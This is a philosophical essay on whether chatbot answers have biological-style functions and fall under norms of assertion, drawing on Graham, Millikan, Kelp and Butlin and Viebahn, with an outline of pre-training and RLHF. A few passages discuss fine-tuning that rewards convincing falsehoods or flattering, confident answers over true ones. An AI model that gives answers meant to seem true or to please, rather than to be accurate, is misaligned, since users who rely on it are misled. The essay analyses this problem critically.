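# Whether AI outputs have functions and norms of assertion, and whether these require understanding

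## What functions and assertions are, and how language models are trained

A chatbot is a computer program that answers people in ordinary language. Current chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use a large language model, a program that is trained on a very large body of writing and then produces text piece by piece. If someone asks a chatbot about France, it may produce the true sentence "Paris is the capital of France". It is unclear whether the chatbot was supposed to produce a true sentence, so that "Lyon is the capital of France" would have been a failure, or whether these are just two strings of words with different probabilities. It is also unclear whether the chatbot has stated that Paris is the capital, as a geography teacher would.

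Philosophers of biology argue about what it means for a thing to have a function, and philosophers of language argue about what it means to assert something. Both debates began before chatbots existed, and most of their examples are about hearts, screwdrivers and people talking.

### Functions and accidental effects

A function, in the sense used here, is what a thing is supposed to do, and so can fail to do. A heart's function is to pump blood. The thumping sound it makes is a by-product, even though doctors find it useful. A heart fails if it stops pumping, but not if it pumps silently. A theory of function has to explain this difference, and usefulness alone cannot explain it. Noses hold up glasses, to take an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), but that is a lucky accident of their shape.

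Graham (2019), in *The Function of Assertion and Social Norms*, sorts the theories into three families: design, causal role and etiological.

On a design theory, a thing's function is whatever its maker intends it to do. The theory allows for malfunction, since even a prototype that has never worked can fall short of its maker's intention. It suits artifacts such as screwdrivers, but it implies that hearts have a function only if someone designed them.

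Causal-role theories, which philosophers associate mainly with Robert Cummins's work of 1975, define a part's function as what it contributes to something the whole system can do. The heart's pumping contributes to the body's capacity to deliver oxygen, much as pistons contribute to a car's capacity to carry people. The part's history and anyone's intentions are irrelevant. One drawback is that a function depends on which capacity one chooses to analyse. Heart sounds add nothing to circulation, but they contribute to diagnosis in a system made up of the doctor, the stethoscope and the patient. One can even analyse what a part contributes to disease or death. Cummins also openly accepts that his account has no place for malfunction. A heart with a hole in its inner wall may circulate too little blood to sustain life, but on his account it "simply lacks that function", as the Stanford Encyclopedia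 of Philosophy puts it.

On an etiological theory, a thing's function is an effect that past instances had and that explains why the thing persists or has its present form. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Teleological Explanations* (2025) applies this to the heart. Pumping helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and so helped bring about today's hearts, whereas the thumping sound did not. The theory allows for malfunction because a damaged heart has the same ancestry as a healthy one, and so keeps the function it fails to perform. Several authors call functions of this sort "proper functions". Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander tie them to natural selection. Graham also allows them to come from learning and manufacture, and adds that the effect must benefit the system. A child keeps tying her shoes in a certain way because it worked before, and factories copy the screwdrivers that drove in screws.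 If learning can create functions, then training a language model may create them too.

1000-Word Philosophy objects to the etiological theory that my heart is supposed to pump my blood, but the pumping of somebody else's blood helped bring my heart into existence. Part of an answer is what Graham calls self-maintenance. By pumping yesterday, my heart kept its own cells alive, which helps explain why it is here today, though this does not cover its first beat. Paul Davies attacks the theory's account of malfunction, which had seemed to be its main strength. He argues that if an organ counts as a heart only because it has the right function, then an organ that cannot pump is not a heart at all, and so not a faulty one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises this dispute, in which Ema Sullivan-Bissett replies that we can identify organs partly by their structure. This reply seems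 good enough for hearts.

Design and etiological theories allow for malfunction, though Davies disputes this for etiological theories. Cummins's theory does not allow for it. Calling a chatbot's false sentence a failure, and not merely an output that somebody dislikes, therefore requires appealing to a design or etiological function.

### Assertion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines asserting as claiming that something is the case. "There is beer in the fridge" would usually be an assertion, while "Is there a beer in the fridge?" is a question and "Put a beer in the fridge!" is a command. Philosophers call all three "speech acts", meaning things that people do by speaking.

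A speaker can use the same words to perform different acts. The logician Gottlob Frege distinguished the content of a sentence from the force with which someone utters it. Someone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" uses the words "it is raining" with their ordinary meaning but does not claim that it is raining.

The sentence about Paris shows the same thing. A pupil may recite it to practise her pronunciation, or a technician may say it to test a microphone, without telling anyone about France. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, use cases like these to show that a person can utter a sentence and understand it without asserting anything. An actor only plays someone who asserts things, and a novelist who writes "Lyon is the capital of France" in a story about an imaginary Europe has not made a mistake. A liar does assert something, which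 is why we can accuse him of lying, so an assertion need not be true or sincere.

On a common definition, to assert something is to present it as true. This report uses that as a working definition, though it leaves much open. A guess also presents something as true, but more weakly. So, in a minimal sense, does an out-of-date label on a bottle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to show that the definition is incomplete. The label's words are meaningful and somebody may rely on them, but perhaps nobody is now using them to claim anything.

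Other philosophers explain assertion by the responsibility the speaker takes on. Charles Sanders Peirce held that asserting a claim makes the speaker liable to penalties if the claim is false and the speaker has no good excuse. Robert Brandom holds that asserting a claim commits the speaker to defending it against legitimate challenges and entitles the hearer to assert whatever follows from it.

### The norms of assertion

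A norm of assertion is a rule about when it is proper to assert something. Timothy Williamson began the present debate in 1996 with the proposal that a single rule governs all assertions. These are the main candidates:

- Truth: assert something only if it is true.
- Belief: assert something only if you believe it.
- Justification: assert something only if you have good enough grounds for believing it.
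- Knowledge: assert something only if you know it.

These norms differ on some unusual cases. Suppose you tell a friend that you have a cat at home, but thieves took it an hour earlier and you had no reason to suspect this. The belief and justification norms permit what you said, because you believed it and had excellent grounds, but the truth and knowledge norms do not. Many people find that verdict harsh, and defenders of the stricter norms reply that you broke the rule blamelessly. Lottery cases favour the knowledge norm. Before anyone has seen the result, it seems wrong to tell a ticket-holder flatly "Your ticket did not win", however many tickets there are. The knowledge norm can explain this, because you do not know that the ticket lost. Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist teacher counts against both the belief and knowledge norms. The teacher tells her class that *Homo sapiens*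 evolved from *Homo erectus* because she recognises that the evidence supports it, and she seems to be doing her job properly even though she cannot bring herself to believe it.

Experiments on ordinary speakers have not settled whether assertion requires truth or knowledge, or only justification. In 2013, John Turri asked people whether Maria, whose inventory wrongly lists a 1990 Rolex among her watches, should tell a guest that she has one. Most said no, which favours truth or knowledge. Kevin Reuter and Peter Brössel pointed out in 2019 that Maria knew her inventory was sometimes mistaken, and that "should" was perhaps the wrong word to ask about. When they changed such details, most people gave the opposite answer. Later work by Neri Marsili and Alex Wiegmann suggests that people had taken "should" to be about what would serve Maria's aims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,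 the balance is now tipping towards justification, but further research is needed.

Of the candidate norms, only the truth norm concerns just the claim and the world, while the others depend on the speaker's beliefs, grounds or knowledge. This difference matters for machines, because anyone can check "Paris is the capital of France" against the truth norm without deciding whether a chatbot has beliefs. But a sentence can meet the norm without the chatbot being under any obligation to meet it.

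A norm is constitutive of assertion if an utterance is an assertion partly because the norm applies to it. The rules of chess are constitutive in the same way, because without them, moving two pieces of wood across a board would not be castling or any other move. Other rules regulate an activity that would exist without them. For example, people could drive before there was a rule to keep to the right. The speaker need not obey a constitutive norm for it to apply, so a false or groundless assertion is still an assertion, though a bad one.

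The term "constitutive" causes some confusion, because an older tradition reserves it for rules that work like definitions and that nobody can break, such as "whoever pulls the sword from the stone counts as king." Peter Pagin, whose objections appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?*, also disputes the comparison with chess. He notes that chess players rarely disagree about the rules and can look them up if they do, while philosophers have argued for decades about the norm of assertion. He also asks what puts such a norm in force for a speaker. Chess players decide to play, but speakers don't seem to make a similar decision before they assert something.

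Pagin's question about force matters especially for chatbots. If the norm is constitutive but not in force for a chatbot, then the chatbot makes no assertions at all, not even bad ones when it produces falsehoods. One proposal, which Williams and Bayne take from Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, is that the norm is in force only for speakers whom listeners can penalise in a way that is bad for the speaker. If the norm is not constitutive, this argument against chatbot assertion fails, although other arguments remain available.

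### How a language model comes to produce a sentence

Training usually has two stages, pre-training and fine-tuning. In pre-training the model learns to predict the next piece of text. Developers gather a huge quantity of writing, and software cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose that "Paris is the capital of France" occurs somewhere in the collection. The process then runs roughly like this:

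1. The model receives the beginning, "Paris is the capital of".
2. It assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Early on, "France" might get 0.2.
3. The training procedure compares this with the token that actually follows in the text, and computes a penalty. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token: about 1.61 for a probability of 0.2, and about 0.11 for 0.9.
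4. The procedure slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model (its weights) so as to make the penalty smaller. "France" becomes a little more probable after those words.

Training repeats these steps across the whole collection. To produce text, the finished model picks a likely token, adds it to the text so far, and predicts again.

No step in this procedure checks whether the sentence is true. If a novel in the collection contains "Paris is the capital of Italy", the procedure makes "Italy" slightly more probable in the same way. Most writers get the capital of France right, so a model that predicts their words well will often produce a true sentence, but the procedure rewards only the match with the text. A model at this stage is also poor at conversation. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with "What is the capital of Spain?", because such questions often appear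 in lists.

Fine-tuning changes this. Developers supply examples of questions with good answers and adjust the weights until answers of that kind become likely. Often, the model then produces two answers to a question, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Lyon is the capital of France", and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to build a second program that predicts which answers people would prefer, and they use its scores to adjust the model again. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. For questions with a checkable answer, developers can use an automatic score instead.

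Truth can now affect the outcome, but only through the person or program that scores the answers. A rater who thinks Lyon is the capital of France pushes the model towards a false answer, and a rater who cares mostly about politeness may hardly push it towards truth at all. The finished chatbot produces the sentence about Paris partly because it was probable text and partly because people, or a scoring program, preferred answers like it.

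Biological traits can have similarly layered histories. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, feathers may first have spread because they helped in mating displays, then helped keep animals warm, and only later served for flight. Which of these is a feather's function depends on how much of the past we count and on what now keeps feathers in the population.

### Function, understanding and responsibility

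We can now ask three questions about the chatbot's sentence. Is it supposed to be true, or only probable? Does the chatbot have to understand what the sentence means, and what follows from it, before the sentence can have such a function or count as an assertion? Who is responsible if the sentence is false?

Something can have a function without being able to make assertions, so a chatbot could have functions without being a speaker in every respect. A smoke alarm's function is to sound when there is smoke, and it fails when its battery is flat, though it understands nothing about smoke or fire. If it stays silent during a fire, people may blame the manufacturer or the landlord who never replaced the battery, but nobody seriously blames the alarm. Making a device respond to correction does not obviously change this. Williams and Bayne quote Butlin and Viebahn, who imagine a thermometer with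 a button for reporting inaccurate readings. After enough complaints, it cleans and recalibrates itself. Butlin and Viebahn still find it implausible that the thermometer asserts anything or that anyone can sanction it.

In other cases too, understanding words and being responsible for them do not go together. An interpreter who translates a minister's false statement understands it, but listeners hold the minister responsible for the falsehood. Someone who signs a contract without reading it may have to answer for terms he does not understand.

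## Arguments on whether AI outputs have functions as biological traits do

On etiological theories, a trait's function comes from its history. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts did so, which helps explain why there are hearts today. Chatbot answers may have functions for a similar reason, since a chatbot answers "Paris" partly because the model produced similar answers during training and a person or a scoring program rated them highly. Whether this history gives the answers a function depends on the details of the theory and on which part of the history is considered.

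Graham's theory is a good place to start, because he wrote it for assertions as well as for hearts and screwdrivers. On his definition, a thing X in a system S has the proper function of doing F if and only if:

1. X does F in S.
2. F benefits S.
3. X persists in S because F benefits S.

A heart's pumping meets all three clauses, where S is the animal. Its thumping meets clause 1, and perhaps clause 2 when a doctor hears something wrong, but not clause 3.

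Clause 1 has to be read loosely, because a stopped heart does not pump. Graham explains that he means the effects of past instances, or of earlier stages of the same thing.

### Why people go on asserting things

In 1973 the philosopher C. A. J. Coady imagined a community of Martians whose language we can translate. Whenever one of them seems to report something that the listener cannot see for himself, the report is false. Coady found four reasons for a Martian not to rely on such reports: they turn out false whenever he checks them; acting on them leads him astray; his own reports are unreliable, and the others may well be like him; and different Martians tell him wildly different things about matters he cannot check. Coady concluded that the Martians would have no practice of reporting, and that any real practice of reporting must be reliable.

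Graham accepts the core of this argument but thinks it lacks a premise, which is that speakers mostly make reports to get others to believe them. Distrust silences speakers because it removes this motive. With this premise added, a practice in which every report is false would die out, so a practice that survives must contain some true reports. It does not follow that most of them are true. People might go on heeding avalanche warnings that were usually false, because a true one saves lives.

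Ruth Millikan reasons in much the same way about the indicative mood, the grammatical form of statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". Speakers keep using a form of words only if listeners respond as hoped often enough, and listeners keep responding that way only if it benefits them. Listeners generally benefit from true beliefs, though a false one occasionally helps them. If indicative sentences never produced true beliefs, listeners would stop believing them and speakers would stop using them. Millikan concludes that the function of the indicative mood is to produce true beliefs in listeners, because this keeps it in use. Graham extends the conclusion to assertion, taking pairs of speakers and listeners as the system S. Assertions produce true beliefs in listeners, these beliefs benefit both parties, and the benefit explains why people keep asserting things.

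The argument depends on both parties benefiting. Honeybees dance to show their hive mates where food is, and dancer and audience both gain if the dance is accurate. Even enemies can both benefit from some information. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator shows that it has seen the hunter, which saves both of them a chase. But a predator that imitates its prey's mating signal gains by deceiving. If this happens too often, receivers stop responding, and the signal changes its function or disappears. People have many motives to deceive one another, so Graham has to explain why assertion survives. He points to shared interests, listeners who check what they hear, reputation, and social norms of truth telling. If all of these failed, assertion could lose the function he gives it.

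Other philosophers give assertion a different function. Kelp (2018), in *Assertion: A Function First Account*, also uses an etiological theory, but argues that the function of assertion is to produce knowledge in hearers. A lucky guess would then fall short even if it gave the hearer a true belief. Tebben, in *Assertions and Their Function*, holds that assertions serve roughly to pass information from people who have it to people who need it. Schiller, in *Directing Thought*, suggests that speakers signal that others can rely on them to act as though something is true, and encourage their hearers to be reliable in the same way. A program that only answers questions fits Schiller's view badly, because it takes few other actions that anyone could rely on. A program that writes "The 9.15 is running" and then books a seat on it fits better. Graham, Kelp and Tebben all care most about whether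 the hearer ends up better informed, and the differences between them hardly matter for a question about the capital of France.

### Applying the definition to a chatbot's answers

To apply Graham's definition to a chatbot, we first have to decide what X is. A single answer appears once, so it cannot persist because of anything. The model's tendency to answer factual questions in a certain way does persist, and an individual answer can take its function from that tendency, even if nobody has produced the same sentence before. Similarly, a bee's dance is supposed to show where a flower patch is, even if no bee had visited that patch until today.

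AI outputs meet clause 1 fairly easily, since people ask chatbots factual questions and often form true beliefs from the answers. Sometimes they form false ones, but a thing can have a function that it rarely performs. For example, the function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, though very few ever do.

Clause 2 is harder, because it depends on what the system S is. If S is the model alone, it is difficult to say what would benefit it. Training makes a penalty smaller, but the penalty is only a number that the procedure uses to adjust the weights. A company may keep the model in service because its answers are accurate, but this benefits the model only if running is better for it than not running. If S is the company, it certainly benefits when accurate answers bring in customers. But the customers, who are outside the system, are then the ones with the true beliefs, and the company would benefit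 just as much from a false answer that satisfied them equally well.

A larger system that includes the model, the company and the users is more promising, because the users gain true beliefs and the company gains income. This is close to Graham's own treatment of assertion, where S includes hearers as well as speakers. It also fits the case of screwdrivers, which factories keep making because people want to drive in screws, and nobody thinks the screwdriver itself has to benefit. It is odd that the model produces the answers while other parts of the system get the benefits, but worker bees similarly dance for the good of the hive even though they rarely have offspring of their own.

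Clause 3 requires this benefit to explain why the tendency persists. The benefit might do so by affecting the model's training, the copying of the finished model, or the model's commercial success.

Training looks like learning, which Graham accepts as a source of functions. Fine-tuning by human feedback strengthens the kinds of answer that raters prefer, much as a child keeps the way of tying her shoes that worked. It also involves a choice between variants, which many etiological theorists require for functions. Graham required this in earlier work but no longer does. Pre-training involves no such choice, because it calculates from the actual text how to adjust the weights instead of trying several continuations and keeping the best. A theorist who requires variants may therefore hold that only fine-tuning creates functions, but Graham no longer has this reason to exclude pre-training.

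But fine-tuning differs from learning to tie one's shoes in a way that matters for Graham's argument. The rater's approval strengthens the tendency, but she usually knows the capital of France already or looks it up. She does not acquire a true belief from the model's answer, and she gains nothing from it except her pay. A teacher who marks a pupil's "Paris" as correct learns nothing from it either. So fine-tuning might give the model's answers the function of being true, or of winning approval, but it does not by itself give them the function of producing true beliefs in hearers. The company may well hire raters because it expects accurate answers to help its customers. That expectation could support a design function, but Graham's definition requires a benefit that has already occurred.

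Copying alone gives even less support for a function. A company may run the same weights on thousands of computers, which explains why the tendency to answer "Paris" is so widespread. But copying preserves wrong answers as exactly as right ones. It supports a function only if the company copied this model rather than another because its true answers had helped people.

Commercial success can depend directly on the benefit to users. Suppose a company offers two versions of a chatbot. People who use the more accurate version make fewer mistakes and keep paying for it, so the company keeps that version and builds the next one from it. Users' true beliefs then help to explain why the tendency persists, and the larger system meets all three clauses. In practice, however, customers keep or drop a whole product. They may stay because it writes good code or pleasant letters, and its accuracy about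 capitals may be only a by-product of these abilities, as the heart's thumping sound is a by-product of its pumping. Customers also miss many errors. Coady's argument implies that a chatbot whose every factual answer was false would lose its audience, but it does not rule out a successful chatbot that is usually right about things users can check and often wrong about things they cannot.

Chatbot answers can therefore have the function that Graham gives to assertion, provided that the benefits to users have affected which models companies keep and how they train them. Nobody can tell whether this has happened without examining the history of each product as well as its answers.

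### Descriptive functions

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that an entity can make assertions only if it produces outputs with descriptive functions and the agents it interacts with can sanction it. This section covers only the first condition, since sanctions bear on the debate about norms. An output has a descriptive function if it is supposed to represent how things are, so that a false output is a failure. For example, a car's fuel gauge has failed if it points to "full" when the tank is empty, whether or not the driver looks at it.

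Graham's function is to have an effect on a hearer, so a true assertion that nobody believes has not performed it. A descriptive function requires only that the output match the world. Fine-tuning is therefore a more promising source of descriptive functions than of Graham's, because a rater can reward an output for matching the world without learning anything from it.

Butlin and Viebahn hold that language models that have only been pre-trained lack descriptive functions. This is plausible because pre-training rewards a model for matching the text, whether or not the text is true. If a confused tourist in a novel writes home, "The capital of France is Lyon", the model does better by predicting "Lyon" than "Paris". If the trained model later produces the tourist's sentence, its training could give grounds for criticizing the sentence as improbable, but not as false.

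According to Butlin and Viebahn, fine-tuning for "groundedness" or "correctness" may change this. Roughly, an answer is grounded if a source supports it, and correct if it is true. If an encyclopedia gives the wrong opening year for a bridge and a chatbot repeats it, the answer is grounded but false. A chatbot fine-tuned only for groundedness would still have done what its training shaped it to do. Its answers would have the function of reporting what sources say. This function is descriptive in a sense, but the answers are supposed to describe the encyclopedia, not the bridge. Fine-tuning for correctness ties answers more directly to the facts about the bridge, but someone has to judge which answers are correct, and that person may be wrong.

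Developers also fine-tune chatbots for several qualities at once, such as accuracy, politeness and brevity. False answers can still be failures, since a trait can have several functions, as feathers may. Accuracy only has to explain part of why the model answers as it does. A descriptive function also does not have to cover everything the chatbot produces. If someone asks for a story set in a France whose capital is Lyon, raters will presumably reward a good story, and its false sentences will not be failures, just as a novelist's are not.

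### Functions inside a pre-trained model

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, take a more generous view of pre-training. They ask whether a model's words can refer to things in the world independently of how people interpret them. Stevan Harnad raised the same question about older AI systems. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese and has to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The learner can look up one string of symbols and find others, but never seems to get from the symbols to the things they stand for. A language model works with long lists of numbers, called vectors, instead of symbols, but seems to have the same problem.

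Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that if training favoured an internal state because it responds to some condition in the world, then the state has the function of tracking that condition, and outputs that depend on the state are about the world. Fine-tuning that rewards factual accuracy can favour such states directly. Pre-training can also do so indirectly, in limited domains where tracking the world helps the model predict text.

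As an example of how the indirect route could work, suppose that the training text includes a quiz transcript in which a contestant answers that the capital of France is Lyon, and the host replies, "No, it's Paris." A model can predict the host's reply more easily if it has an internal state that tracks the actual capital, and not just what the last speaker said. If training strengthened a state because tracking the capital improved the model's predictions, there is a good case that the state's function is to track which city is the capital.

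This does not contradict Butlin and Viebahn's conclusion about pre-trained models. The same model also has to predict the contestant's mistake, and it does well if it gives "Lyon" a high probability. So a state inside the model could have the function of tracking the capital even though the model's sentences do not have the function of being true. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, the state helps to make "Lyon" refer to Lyon. But a meaningful sentence may be a joke or a line from a novel rather than an assertion. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that models' outputs can have meaning of their own, not that models understand anything or perform linguistic acts.

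Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reach a similar conclusion about internal states. They describe training as a form of artificial selection, in which an arrangement of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the penalty. They also grant that training puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the truth, since it rewards plausible text and then pleasing text. A state in the model could still have a function besides predicting or pleasing, such as tracking the capital of France, if that was how it helped the model to predict text. Similarly, natural selection favours catching flies only because it helps frogs leave more offspring, but we still think the frog's visual system is supposed to detect prey, because detecting prey is how it helped frogs reproduce.

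One of Goldstein and Levinstein's main examples is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. The researchers could tell from its internal states which squares were black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When they altered those states, the model's choice of moves changed accordingly. Training plausibly favoured these states because tracking the board helps to predict legal moves. But Othello is an unusually favourable case, because the list of moves determines the position on the board. Human writing is full of mistakes and inventions, so a model may predict text about France well by tracking what people usually write about the country rather than the facts about it.

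In discussing whether language models use language as we do, Grindrod (2024) begins with two cases from earlier philosophers. An ant crawling on a beach happens to trace the words "Nero played while Rome burned", and a trained parrot reproduces the sounds of the same sentence. Neither has used the sentence meaningfully, and Grindrod asks whether the same is true of language models.

On an etiological theory, the ant's track and the parrot's sentence lack a descriptive function for different reasons. The ant's track is an accident that no feedback from earlier tracks shaped. Feedback did shape the parrot's sentence, but the trainer was rewarding the sounds and would have rewarded them whatever Nero did. A model that has only been pre-trained is closer to the parrot, because training shaped its sentences, mainly to resemble what people write. Fine-tuning for correctness makes the model less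 like this parrot. If a trainer gave a parrot a nut for saying "rain" only when it was raining, the call would arguably have a descriptive function, whether or not the parrot understood it.

### Systems that maintain themselves

Someone could accept all this about training and still deny that chatbot outputs have functions as hearts do. A heart is part of an animal that keeps itself alive, and by pumping, the heart helps to maintain itself. Graham treats self-maintenance as one of several sources of functions, but the objector treats it as the only one. On this view, a weak heartbeat is a failure rather than just a difference because the animal may die of it. A language model doesn't depend on its answers in this way. If it answers "Lyon", the computers that run it draw the same electricity and its weights don't change.

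An obvious reply is that screwdrivers have functions even though they do not maintain themselves. The objector can answer that a screwdriver's function comes from people, since slipping is a failure for the user and not for the screwdriver. This seems right, but it concedes most of what is in dispute. If a chatbot's false answer is a failure in the same way, then the answer was still supposed to be true, and the objector has shown only that this standard comes from people.

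A bolder reply enlarges the system again. Graham counts beehives and social groups among the systems that maintain themselves, and perhaps a company with its chatbot and its customers is another. Accurate answers keep the customers, who pay for the computers that run the chatbot. But this reply may count too many effects as functions. A slot machine that often shows two cherries and a lemon keeps gamblers playing, and their money keeps the casino open and the machine plugged in. The display would then have the function of misleading gamblers into thinking that they had nearly won.

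Graham's benefit clause blocks this result if the system S includes the gamblers, because they lose by it, but not if S is the casino alone. The bolder reply is therefore persuasive only for systems that include the people who rely on the chatbot's answers, and only if those people have gained from them. Even then, the answers have their function as parts of a human institution, which does not show that the model by itself is anything like an organism.

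I think the objection succeeds against the claim that a model has functions entirely of its own, but it does not show that the model's outputs have no functions.

### Flies, and answers that only seem true

Even if chatbot outputs have etiological functions, it may be unclear what those functions are. The same problem arises in a much-discussed example about frogs. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference paper that rejects the etiological approach to AI, sets out the standard account. If some activity in the brains of ancestral frogs helped them multiply by carrying information about flies, then the same activity in today's frogs has the function of carrying that information, and so represents flies.

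But frogs also snap at other small, dark, moving things. Where frogs evolved, such things were mostly food, so one could equally say that the activity has the function of detecting small, dark, moving things. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Karen Neander takes this view of toads. Suppose an experimenter flicks a pellet past a frog and it snaps. Something has gone wrong if the function is to detect flies, but not if it is to detect small, dark, moving things.

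The same problem arises for an answer that a rater approved. Training may have favoured such answers because they were true or because they seemed true to the rater. A chatbot that produces a convincing falsehood has therefore failed if its answers are supposed to be true, but has succeeded if they are supposed to seem true.

Millikan looks at what the receiver of a signal gains, which suggests a reply. Frogs survived by eating flies, not pellets, so flies explain why the snapping persisted. Similarly, a traveller who relies on a chatbot for train times gains if the time is right, and misses her train if it only looks right. Where users' gains drive the feedback, this reply favours truth as the function of the chatbot's outputs.

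It works less well where raters drive the feedback. Suppose that a frog snaps at 100 small, dark, moving things, of which 90 are flies and 10 are inedible specks. Only the flies nourish the frog, so only they help to explain why frogs still snap. Now suppose that a rater approves 100 answers that seem true to her, of which 90 are true and 10 are convincing falsehoods. All 100 approvals affect the weights, and each falsehood counts as much as each truth. Nothing separates the truths from the falsehoods after the rater approves them, the way the frog's stomach separates flies from specks after the snap. This difference seems serious to me, and it makes the problem worse for chatbots than for frogs.

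A defender of truth can reply that raters approve of "Paris" because they learned it from atlases and teachers, and atlases give Paris as the capital of France because it is the capital. So the fact about Paris helps to explain almost every approval of that answer. Mistakes often lack such a common cause. If one rater believes the capital is Lyon and another believes it is Marseille, their approvals train the model toward different answers, while raters who know the capital all train it toward the same one. Across many raters, truth may then explain more of the model's final tendency than any particular mistake does.

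This is a good reply for questions on which raters err at random. It fails where they share a misconception, or where most of them prefer confident or flattering answers, because fine-tuning can then reward a falsehood as consistently as the truth. Experiments on what fine-tuning rewards could show how often this happens.

One could also accept the less flattering description, as Neander does for toads, and say that fine-tuning by human ratings gives outputs the function of seeming true. A convincing falsehood would then perform its function, though it would not be what people want from a chatbot. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* instead ties an AI system's functions to what people want from it, that is, what they design, deploy or use it to do.

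Automatic scoring can sometimes play the same role as the frog's stomach. A program that rewards only correct answers to sums gives no reward for a convincing wrong answer, so it is fairly safe to conclude that training has given arithmetic outputs the function of being correct. Automatic scoring of history questions, however, usually depends on an answer key that somebody wrote, and if the key gives a wrong date, training will favour that date.

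## Arguments on whether the norms of assertion apply to AI systems

If fine-tuning has given a chatbot's answers the function of being true, they resemble the readings of a fuel gauge. A gauge that sticks at "full" has failed, but nobody thinks it has wronged the driver. By contrast, a passenger who says "The tank is full" without looking has broken a norm of assertion, and the driver can hold it against her.

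So having a function may not be enough to make an output an assertion. Pagin asks what puts a norm in force for a speaker. Some philosophers answer that the speaker must understand the norm, others that the speaker must commit to it, and others that the speaker must be someone who can be penalized for breaking it.

### What keeps speakers truthful

Speakers sometimes gain more from a falsehood than from the truth, yet the practice of assertion survives. Graham calls the problem of explaining this the "stability problem". It hardly arises when speaker and hearer want the same thing. If a friend is picking you up from the airport, you have no reason to give her the wrong arrival time. Millikan thinks such cases are common enough to sustain the practice. Graham does not claim she is wrong, but he looks for other things that could sustain it in case she is.

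One support is the vigilance of listeners, who compare what they hear with what they already know and ask for reasons. Another is reputation. If Annie lies to Barney and he finds out, he stops believing her, and so does Christine when he tells her. Annie wants people to keep believing her, so she learns to tell the truth even when a lie would be convenient.

Graham puts most weight on social norms. In many parts of the United States, people think badly of you if you don't hold a shop door for the stranger behind you. In South Korea, he writes, people let the door close without thinking about it. A social norm exists when a group embraces a rule, demands that others follow it and disapproves of those who don't, and these attitudes lead people to comply. Some comply to avoid guilt or shame, others because they fear disapproval. Graham argues that "tell the truth" is a norm of this kind.

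Such a norm can change which choice is best for the speaker. Suppose a car seller gains 5 by lying about the mileage and 3 by telling the truth. She will lie if she cares only about these gains. But if she also expects shame and disapproval that lower the value of lying by 4, lying is worth only 1 to her, and she does better to tell the truth.

These supports work unevenly for chatbots. Users can be vigilant about answers they can check. A company with a bad reputation loses customers. Shame and disapproval may influence the people who build and sell the chatbot, but there is little reason to think they influence the model as they do the car seller.

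This does not mean that the chatbot's answers have no function. Graham's argument requires something to keep the answers true often enough, but it need not act on the chatbot itself. An airport's departures board, for example, stays accurate because the people who run it would get into trouble if it didn't. So the function of a chatbot's answers may depend on norms that apply to somebody but not to the chatbot. These norms matter most when the company's interests conflict with the user's, for example when flattering answers sell better than accurate ones and users can't easily tell the difference.

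### Deriving the norm from the function

Chris Kelp and Mona Simion connect function and norm more directly. They use the function that Kelp gives assertion, producing knowledge in hearers, to explain the norm. Roughly, the reasoning is:

1. A thing with a function has a normal way of performing it. Hearts normally circulate blood by beating regularly.
2. The thing works properly when it works in that way, even if bad luck prevents it from succeeding.
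3. Assertions normally produce knowledge in hearers because the speakers have knowledge to pass on.
4. So an assertion is proper only if the speaker knows what she asserts.

This explains why a speaker who knows what she is talking about has done nothing wrong if her listener stubbornly refuses to believe her.

This reasoning does not appeal to penalties, interests or consciousness. Hearts are supposed to beat regularly even though they have no awareness of this norm. If a chatbot's answers belong to the same functional kind as human assertions, the knowledge norm should apply to them for the same reason. Williams and Bayne also cite Simion and Kelp in suggesting that speakers may need only an implicit grasp of the norms. The function-first approach therefore seems fairly favorable to the idea that machines can make assertions.

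It still faces two difficulties. First, the answers must have the function of producing knowledge in hearers, which depends on whether benefits to users have shaped the product. Second, the chatbot must be able to know things. If it can't, the theory seems to imply that it makes assertions, all of them improper. A defender could instead say that the answers aren't assertions, because something incapable of working in the normal way does not belong to the kind. Davies makes the same argument about hearts that cannot pump, and it is no less contentious when applied to assertion.

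The derived norm is also rather weak, since something can violate it without wronging anyone. An irregular heartbeat is defective, for example, but people don't resent the heart as they resent a careless informant. A function-first theorist can reply that assertion doesn't require being open to blame, so a chatbot could still assert things. Butlin and Viebahn deny that assertion and blame can be separated so easily.

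### Sanctions

Butlin and Viebahn regard assertion as a social practice, and argue that only an entity that other participants can sanction is able to take part in it. As Williams and Bayne report the view, sanctioning a speaker requires that:

- listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility;
- the speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do;
- losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Annie meets all of these conditions. Butlin and Viebahn think that chatbots meet the tracking condition, because users can notice how often a chatbot is right and whether it contradicts itself. They think some chatbots may also be sensitive to this tracking, because human assessments shape them during fine-tuning.

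However, a chatbot's sensitivity differs from Annie's. Raters' judgements change the model before its release. If a user later stops trusting the chatbot, its weights stay the same unless the company uses such complaints in further training. The company therefore largely decides whether the chatbot responds to its reputation.

According to Butlin and Viebahn, even advanced chatbots do not meet the condition that losing credibility must be bad for them. They do not offer a full theory of interests, but they suggest that to have interests, a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something in itself or its surroundings. They see little reason to think that current chatbots meet either requirement. If everyone stops using a chatbot, its owners lose money, but on this view nothing bad has happened to the chatbot.

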